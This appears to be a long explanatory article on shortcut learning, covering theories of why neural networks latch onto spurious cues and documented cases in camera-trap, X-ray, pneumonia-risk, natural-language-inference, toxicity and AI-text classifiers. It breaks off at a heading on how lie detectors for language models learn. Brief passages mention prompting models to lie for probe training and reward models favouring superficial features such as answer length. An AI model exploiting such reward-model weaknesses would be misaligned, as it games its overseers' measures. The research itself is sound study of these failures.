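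*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two interacting features of unequal strength in a very wide network trained with the usual classification loss. In a small demonstration, separating two curved bands of points required a curved boundary. Shifting the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, made the network ignore one of the two dimensions, even with longer training.

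The paper also describes a hypothetical chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on it would learn to follow the arrows, even though the page would still contain everything it needed to learn chess. In this view, the harm comes from failing to learn chess, and knowing about the arrows would do little damage if the network had learned chess too.

### Simple features and available features

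"Easy" has meant large or frequent so far, but it can also mean simple. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it. The boundary needs only one piece if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, but four if the two classes alternate along a line in five slabs.

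"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" describes networks trained on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex features together made essentially no difference. The result was the same for images with a handwritten digit placed above a photograph. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. The networks used the digits and ignored the vehicles.

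The preference for simple features could also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. In one dataset, noise limited the simple feature to 95% accuracy, yet networks relied on it exclusively even though the complex features could still reach 100%. The two-feature model can't produce this result, because its best rule uses a cue only as far as the cue improves accuracy.

These datasets are artificial because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a rigorous definition for networks with a single hidden layer and shows that simplicity bias occurs in them.

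In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) treat size and simplicity as part of a feature's *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They distinguish this from *predictivity*, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. They increased availability by amplifying a feature and reduced it by passing the feature through layers of random nonlinear functions. Some reliance on a correlated cue can be statistically justified, so they subtracted the best classifier's reliance on the cue from the network's and called the difference *shortcut bias*.

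In these experiments, the core feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time. When the other feature was equally reliable but more available, networks relied more on it. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less reliable. Deeper networks were more biased towards the available feature. In a version with pictures, where the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, an image classifier relied more on the colour of the larger shape even when it was the less reliable one. This may help explain why classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which fill more of a picture than the object does.

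Linear models showed almost no bias here, unlike in the logistic regression example above, because the classes overlapped. No classifier could be perfect, and one set of weights was best. Multiplying a feature by ten would then divide its best weight by ten and leave the predictions unchanged. A feature's size affects how quickly a linear model learns it, but this matters for the final model only if training stops early or if many sets of weights fit perfectly. Hermann and colleagues did find a bias in networks with nonlinear units, even with a single hidden layer, and their theoretical analysis of wide two-layer networks is consistent with this.

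### The margin account

Another explanation concerns the solution that training approaches. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering the usual loss by making the weights larger and the scores more extreme. In linear models, the weights gradually approach the direction with the largest *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. This is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 for the correct label. Aahlad Puli and co-workers identified this tendency to maximize the margin as a main cause of shortcuts, and Vaishnavh Nagarajan and co-workers made a related geometric argument earlier.

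The smallest weights can favour the cue even when the training data include exceptions. Suppose a training set has 100 examples. A core feature of ±1 matches the label in all of them, and a cue of ±10 matches it in 95. Each example also has a quirk of size 10 that no other example shares, such as a particular speck in a photograph.

- *Using the core feature:* a weight of 1 gives every example a score of 1. The squared weights add up to 1.
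- *Using the cue:* a weight of 0.1 gives the 95 ordinary examples a score of 1 and the five exceptions a score of −1. A weight of 0.2 on each exception's quirk then raises its score to 1. The squared weights add up to 0.01 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.21.

Following the cue and memorising the exceptions takes much smaller weights than learning the core feature. The solution with the smallest weights combines both approaches. It gets every training example right, including the exceptions, but gets every new exception wrong because it has never seen the new example's quirk.

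### Two theories from 2026

Most of these arguments cover linear models or networks that behave much like them. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar analyse a nonlinear network throughout training. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a function called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is a cue that matches the label except in a small share λ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise.

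Neither of the first two numbers correlates with the label on its own, so a network has to combine them, but it can use the cue directly. The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which takes each step using a fresh batch of examples. Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, the signs of the network's weights line up so that every neuron pushes the output the way the cue points.
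2. The network's response to the cue then grows exponentially. Its response to the XOR pattern grows too, but from a much weaker start.
3. Once the network classifies the ordinary examples confidently, the error signal shrinks. The response to the cue keeps growing slowly, and the response to XOR almost stops.

In the theorem, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions as *d* grows. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the cue. The main condition is that exceptions are very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log *d*.

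Simulations suggest that when exceptions are more common, the response to the cue stops growing and then falls, which lets some neurons learn XOR later in training. The network still doesn't forget the cue, and separate groups of neurons handle the two features. In a simplified version with one neuron and no XOR signal, the cue's contribution to the score settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ). With 5% exceptions that is ln 19, the same weight the best rule gave the cue in the two-feature model. The XOR response in this version then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%. A network may therefore just need much longer to learn the core feature when exceptions are rare.

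*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which measures, for every pair of inputs, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In a very wide network, the kernel barely changes during training. Its *eigenfunctions* are patterns of outputs that the network learns independently of one another. With squared-error loss, the error in a pattern after time *t* is its initial error multiplied by e<sup>−ηλ*t*</sup>, where λ is now the pattern's *eigenvalue*, so the network learns a pattern with twice the eigenvalue in half the time.

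Lim and colleagues apply this to linear networks and data that form clusters, most of which contain the cue. They show that patterns associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the cue first. Larger clusters can also have more influence after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size π/(σ² + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the average scatter within clusters. For two clusters with 95% and 5% of the data, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05 when the scatter is 1, but 0.99 and 0.83 when it is 0.01, so the imbalance mostly disappears. These are the weights of the best linear rule for the data, so in this respect the kernel theory agrees with the statistical explanation.

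They also tested pretrained image classifiers on photographs of birds and celebrities. The labels the classifiers had effectively learned matched the top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. The researchers found those learned labels by inspecting the classifiers' own predictions, so this result supports the theory less than it might seem to.

### Which of two features wins?

Researchers recently compared many features directly by fine-tuning (further training) Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to sort passages into two categories that differed in two ways at once. In one experiment, the categories were Spanish code and English prose. When the researchers then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

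The researchers ran 1,326 such contests among 37 features and gave each feature a *strength*, a single number much like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicts which feature the model will follow and how confidently. Strengths estimated without a particular pair still predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, were among the weakest.

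The researchers also trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. For probes, a feature's strength was close to a measure of how far it shifted the average activations, much as size mattered in the logistic regression example. This measure predicted the results of fine-tuning less well. A single number for each feature also can't explain some of the results. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones learned mood. When the researchers swapped the moods, so that the confident passages were sad, the model learned confidence.

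These results are less certain than the published theorems. AI agents did most of the work. The researcher who directed it thought at least one of the many conclusions was probably wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when someone retrains a network or changes its data.

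| Explanation | What favours the cue | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | It improves accuracy | Reliance disappears if the core feature predicts perfectly |
| Underspecification | Arbitrary details of training | Copies trained with different seeds rely on different features |
| Simplicity bias | It needs a simpler boundary | A simple cue can win even when it is less accurate |
| Gradient starvation | The network learns it first | Weakening the cue makes the network learn more about the core feature |
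| Margin | It allows smaller weights | Discouraging extreme scores reduces reliance |
| Kernel | It is present in most examples | Some reliance remains even without extreme scores |

Researchers disagree about how much chance matters. D'Amour and colleagues concluded from the BERT experiments that a network's design doesn't force it to use a shortcut. Hermann and colleagues describe shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear designs. Both findings could hold if chance affects which feature a network learns only when the features have similar strengths. In the language model experiments, retraining sometimes changed which of two similarly strong features the model learned. In about 40% of the runs with similarly strong features, the model learned neither and gave the same answer to almost everything.

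The margin account also seems to conflict with simplicity bias. Under this account, training favors a large margin, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found boundaries very close to the data. *Gradient Starvation* offers a way to reconcile the two by suggesting that a network can have a large margin in its internal representation but a small one in the original input space.

It is less clear how much margins contribute to the problem. Lim and colleagues prove that, for linear networks, an increasingly strong penalty on extreme scores leads to the same boundary as training with squared error. That boundary can still favour the cue. But *Gradient Starvation* reports that such a penalty raised test accuracy on coloured digits from 23.7% to 68.4%, where colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of the training pictures and only 10% of the test pictures. The researchers used test data to choose the strength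 of the penalty, so this result shows what it can do under favourable conditions. The network still learned the colours, but it became less confident in them and learned the shapes as well.

The explanations also differ on whether the number or the share of exceptions matters. In the XOR theorem, the share determines whether the network can learn the core feature. In the margin example, each exception adds its own penalty, so the number matters more. The researchers working with Qwen added passages in which the two features disagreed and labelled them according to the weaker one. The effect depended on the number of passages added, not on their share of the training data.

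## What have image and medical classifiers been caught using?

Much of the research on why training favours a cue used data built to contain one. In wildlife photographs, X-rays and hospital records, classifiers have also picked up cues that nobody added deliberately. These cues came from animals' usual surroundings, the way people assembled the data, or the care patients had already received.

### Two famous stories

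The most often repeated examples are poor evidence. One is a classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but detected snow instead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built it that way for *Why Should I Trust You?*, to test whether explaining a model's predictions helps people recognise a bad model. They hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did.

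They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students, including a husky on snow that it called a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After seeing which parts of each photograph had driven the prediction, only three still trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow. The researchers wrote that they had trained the bad classifier intentionally, but others have retold the story as an accident. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mentions it alongside classifiers that did learn a cue by mistake.

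In the other story, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but it learns to recognize the weather, because the tanks and the empty woods were photographed on different days. Gwern Branwen searched for the source and reports in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that there doesn't seem to be one. Versions differ on whether the tanks were in sunshine or under cloud, and in some the cue is the time of day or how the film was developed. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who published an influential version in 1992, called it a "legend".

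Branwen thinks the tank story probably grew out of a remark at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting, at a talk in about 1963 on a network that detected tanks, that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have recorded whether he was right. One team that worked on detecting tanks in aerial photographs at the time used a processing step that removes overall brightness, so its network probably couldn't have made this mistake.

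### Animals and their surroundings

Better evidence about backgrounds comes from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. The background at each site barely changes, and each site has its own mix of species. If most of the animals at one site are coyotes, the rocks and bushes there are evidence that a picture shows a coyote.

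The researchers trained a standard image classifier on pictures taken at ten sites on even-numbered days. It misclassified 19.06% of animal pictures taken at the same sites on odd-numbered days, and 41.04% of those from nine new sites in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar at the old and new sites, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

When the researchers cropped the pictures around the animals, the error rates fell to 8.14% at the old sites and 19.56% at the new ones, so the classifier was still more than twice as likely to be wrong at a new site. The experiment shows that the classifier depended on something about the sites, but not how much of this was the background. A crop still includes a little background, and the lighting, camera and viewing angle also vary between sites. Cropping also makes the animal larger in the picture, which should help any classifier.

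Beery and colleagues also tested a commercial image recognition service on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow in a pasture correctly with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two pictures of cows on beaches. The link between cows and pastures is world-induced, like the one between waterbirds and water, so collecting more photographs would not remove it. Researchers still use the camera-trap pictures for this kind of test. *WildIng* (2026), which describes a model for recognising animals in unfamiliar regions, pairs them with pictures from the African savanna.

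### Signs of where an image came from

Other cues exist only because of how people collected the data. PASCAL VOC 2007, for years a standard test for image classifiers, contains 9,963 photographs from Flickr. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a tag naming their source. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues mapped which pixels contributed to a classifier's decisions and found that one successful model was relying on the tag. It used Fisher vectors, an older method based on statistical summaries of small patches of an image. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the model much less confident that they showed horses. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

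A deep neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected it. But it used the padding around images to identify aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had to pad the edges of the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue because of the sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's answers.

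Hospitals also leave marks on their images. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

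A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images. The combined AUC is higher because many of the comparisons pair a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't, and the network can get these right just by recognising the hospital.

A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image can predict pneumonia using the hospital alone. About 91.5% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. When an image with pneumonia is compared with one without it, the rule ranks them correctly 0.915 × 0.80, or 73%, of the time. In another 25% of comparisons, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues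 measured 0.861 on their test images.

They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. Technicians place a metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and the hospitals use different markers. But removing the markers would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions could each identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

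To test whether the pneumonia detector would use this information, the researchers built five training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They tested the trained detectors on new images from the same two hospitals and on images from Indiana University's hospital network.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
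|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia, performance improved on images from the training hospitals and got worse on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The result is still unusually direct evidence that the model used the hospital as a cue, because the researchers changed little besides the strength of that cue.

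Training at a single hospital might not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images.

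This problem was extreme in the rush to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, when many teams took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this setup with 408 COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 NIH images of other patients. Their models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the region around Valencia in Spain. Simpler models had the same problem.

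DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. Swapping in the style of left-right marker more common in the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. These swaps had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

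Age was another possible cue. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray*, most published studies took their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a collection of children aged one to five. A detector trained on those children and on adults with COVID-19 could do well just by recognising adults. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes models that could still use differences between sources even after the researchers had avoided large age gaps and cropped the images to the lungs. This may be because sicker patients lie down for their X-rays, or because a hospital might use one particular machine in its COVID-19 ward.

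Testing at another hospital can also miss a cue that both hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's position helped predict COVID-19 in both of their datasets. Some of the performance that remained in the Valencia test may therefore also have come from such cues. They concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of the disease.

### Signs of treatment

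A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, and the tube shows up clearly on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a well-known model trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

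Detection matters most in the cases without chest drains, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed, and a treated pneumothorax is usually harmless.

The difference in AUC doesn't prove that the model used the drain, because doctors may be more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. In two collections of X-rays, models were more confident that a patient had a pneumothorax when the X-ray showed a drain, even among patients without a pneumothorax.

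Testing in more hospitals might not expose this cue, because hospitals everywhere use drains. Zech and colleagues warned that a model could therefore perform well at new hospitals and still be of little use in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains.

Surgical ink beside a skin lesion is a similar trace of a medical decision. In 2019, Winkler and co-workers tested its effect on a classifier meant to distinguish moles from melanomas. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that the classifier rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when there were markings beside them. This significantly reduced its specificity, the share of harmless moles it identified as harmless.

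### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s study in which researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a less accurate system, which produced rules that people could read, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors had good reason to care about this part of a patient's medical history, whereas the cue in the X-ray cases was a visible object that a radiologist could learn to ignore.

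The doctors on the project thought the rule was probably a true pattern, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), adds that asthmatics probably also notice breathing problems sooner and get help faster. The doctors based their explanation on their knowledge of how hospitals worked, and neither account reports a direct test of it.

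Some invented figures show why the pattern would be dangerous to act on. Suppose that 95% of asthmatics with pneumonia go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and that 25% of those treated at home die. The death rate among asthmatics is then

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%.

In one of the study's real datasets, 10.86% of the 14,199 patients died, so a predicted death rate of 6% would make asthmatics look like good candidates for treatment at home. But if hospitals sent them home, about 25% would die. The 6% prediction was correct only while doctors treated asthma as a serious risk, and using it to decide on treatment would end that practice.

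An ordinary test set can't reveal this, and neither can records from any other hospital that treated asthmatics the same way. The labels accurately recorded who had died, whereas a system that uses the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they need has inaccurate labels. To decide whom to admit, doctors need to know how likely an asthmatic is to die if treated at home, but the records contained few such cases. Caruana and colleagues point out that it would usually be unethical to change patients' treatment just to collect better data.

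The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and knew several ways to correct it. They were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't discovered. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project used logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

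Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that is accurate but still readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>ij</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>).

Each function *f* can take any shape, and a doctor can view it as a graph. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned that asthma lowered the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with lung disease or past chest pain, like those with asthma, received earlier or more intensive care. Their worry about undiscovered patterns was therefore probably justified.

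The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Doctors probably didn't order this test for patients who looked healthy. The missing result was therefore evidence of a doctor's opinion, like the ink around a skin lesion.

A doctor can correct the readable model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing its graph. Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data before training does not solve the problem. The records also list conditions such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a model trained without asthma could attribute some of the same effect to those.

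Caruana considers the asthma pattern valid for some purposes. An insurer should use it to estimate how many patients will survive and how much their future care will cost, because the insurer's estimate doesn't change how doctors treat those patients.

### Audits of newer medical models

Most of these studies are from before 2020 and used older models, but audits from 2026 have found related problems in newer ones. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) examined convolutional networks, used in most of the X-ray studies above, and vision transformers, a more recent design. Their data included chest X-rays, skin lesions and tissue slides. They found several shortcut patterns within each dataset, in different parts of the image and with different error rates. Their method requires an auditor to know which attribute to suspect,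 such as a patient's sex.

The cause of a failure may not appear in hospital records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) deals with errors linked to subtle differences in how a machine acquired the image. An audit that compares results only by age, sex or diagnosis could miss these errors, as it could have missed the reversed images at Mount Sinai.

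*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers general-purpose models that process both images and text, as well as medical ones such as MedGemma. Their overall accuracy hid a collapse in performance on particular findings. The researchers repeated their main test on pneumothorax images in which a radiologist had outlined the trapped air, because the labels on the NIH images came from written reports and included patients who had already been treated. They also gave every demographic group the same mix of findings, because differences between groups might otherwise only reflect different illnesses.

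A drop like this can also occur without a shortcut, because some findings are harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a hip fracture detector that caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, and they attributed the difference to the faintness of the fractures rather than to a misleading cue.

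## What have text classifiers and lie detectors been caught using?

The cues that misled image and medical classifiers came from scanners, scenery and treatment. Text classifiers often pick up cues from the habits of the people who wrote or labelled the examples. Many lie detectors for language models are probes, and their cues often come from the instructions researchers use to make a model lie.

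### Guessing the answer from half the question

In *natural language inference*, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair by whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Researchers built two large collections of these pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), by showing paid online workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis for each label.

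In natural language inference, the label describes how a premise and a hypothesis relate, so it should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

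The workers often contradicted a premise by negating something, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. For entailment they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", and for neutral hypotheses they added a cause or purpose. The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged these habits. Their sample premise had two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypotheses mentioned animals outdoors and puppies running to catch a stick.

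Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. The second score is still far above chance, so that model was not relying on give-away words alone, and the easy items may also have been easier for other reasons. Deleting the easy items from the training data would not necessarily help. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

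### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a shortcut that uses both sentences: answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Among the MNLI training examples where this rule applies, 2,158 support it and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model could use a second shortcut for those and keep the first.

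Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but the premise implies the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. The table shows BERT's scores on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI. Guessing would score 50% in each cell.

| What the hypothesis copies | A pair where the inference fails | BERT, inference holds | BERT, inference fails |
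|---|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| A run of consecutive words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

The same model scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. It was wrong on every pair that only swapped subject and object, even though other research had found that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed the failure mostly to the training data. Online workers also found HANS hard, getting 76% of a sample right, but unlike the model they did about equally well whether or not the inference held. Three linguists averaged 97%.

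Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data raised BERT's score on HANS to about 100%. To check whether BERT had only memorised the templates, the researchers left some kinds of sentence out of the added examples. In one run, they added passive sentences where the inference fails but none where it holds. BERT then misclassified every passive sentence where the inference holds, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that passives never imply anything.

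### Newer language models

An ordinarily trained BERT still does poorly on HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a score of 52.4%, and 9.5% on the pairs that reuse the premise's words in an invalid inference. Larger models do much better when given only the question, with no examples. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI this way.

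Fine-tuning on MNLI can still leave a newer model with the old weakness. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI, and they got only 39.2% and 45.1% of the failing HANS pairs right. Size also seems to matter. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, with examples in the prompt but no fine-tuning, and it scored 52.3% on HANS.

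A related shortcut is to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that six models judged the validity of syllogisms with more than 95% accuracy. But Llama 3.2 3B's answers matched believability 14.5 percentage points more often than they matched validity.

High scores on familiar tests leave open whether a model has reasoned, used cues, or seen the test items before. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to separate these by deleting words from the test items and measuring how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

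*R* = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

*R* is the percentage of its advantage over chance that a model keeps on the altered text, so a model whose accuracy fell from 90% to 70% on a three-label test would have *R* = 65. With all nouns deleted, every system that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 72% of its advantage on MNLI. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models, these systems kept 14% to 29%.

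The researchers then built 368 new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which none of the eight language models could have seen. Some items followed MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not" and "never", reversed the order in all seven models tested this way. The models had clearly been using the cues, and memorization could not explain the results.

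But the eight models did not need these cues to do well, since they got 93% to 98% of complete cue-free items right. Those items were fairly easy, though, and a single volunteer had checked most of them. On the original MNLI items, the researchers could clearly link the surviving accuracy to give-away words in only three of the models, so the other five may have used different cues there.

The cues remain when a language model writes the text instead of online workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone got 72% of SNLI right and 88% of a similar test set that GPT-4 wrote.

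### Toxicity filters

A toxicity filter is supposed to detect abusive language. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and co-workers studied filters trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, because people often used it as an insult. The filters learned to treat the word as evidence of toxicity and gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The correlation was real, and it could have arisen even if every label was correct. Adding harmless text that contained identity words such as "gay" to the training data reduced the problem.

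In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found a different fault in collections of tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. The labellers had marked tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets, and classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to call such tweets offensive. When the researchers drew labellers' attention to a writer's likely dialect or race, the labellers marked fewer of these tweets as offensive. Part of the error was in the labels, so even a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would have misjudged what some writers meant.

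### Detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text has the same problem as a spam filter, because the source of a text cannot be read directly from its words. Many detectors have relied on *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely each word is according to a language model. Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity, but so does text by anyone who uses common words and simple constructions.

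In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they were mostly right about essays by American schoolchildren. To test whether vocabulary was responsible, the researchers had ChatGPT reword the TOEFL essays in richer language. The detectors then flagged only about 12% of them, even though ChatGPT had helped write them.

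That experiment is good evidence about early detectors, but not about all detectors. In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at the testing company ETS trained detectors on essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions exam that many non-native speakers take. These detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native writers. The bias therefore depends on which features a detector uses and whose writing it learns from. Reward models can also favor superficial features, such as the length of an answer.

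### How a lie detector learns

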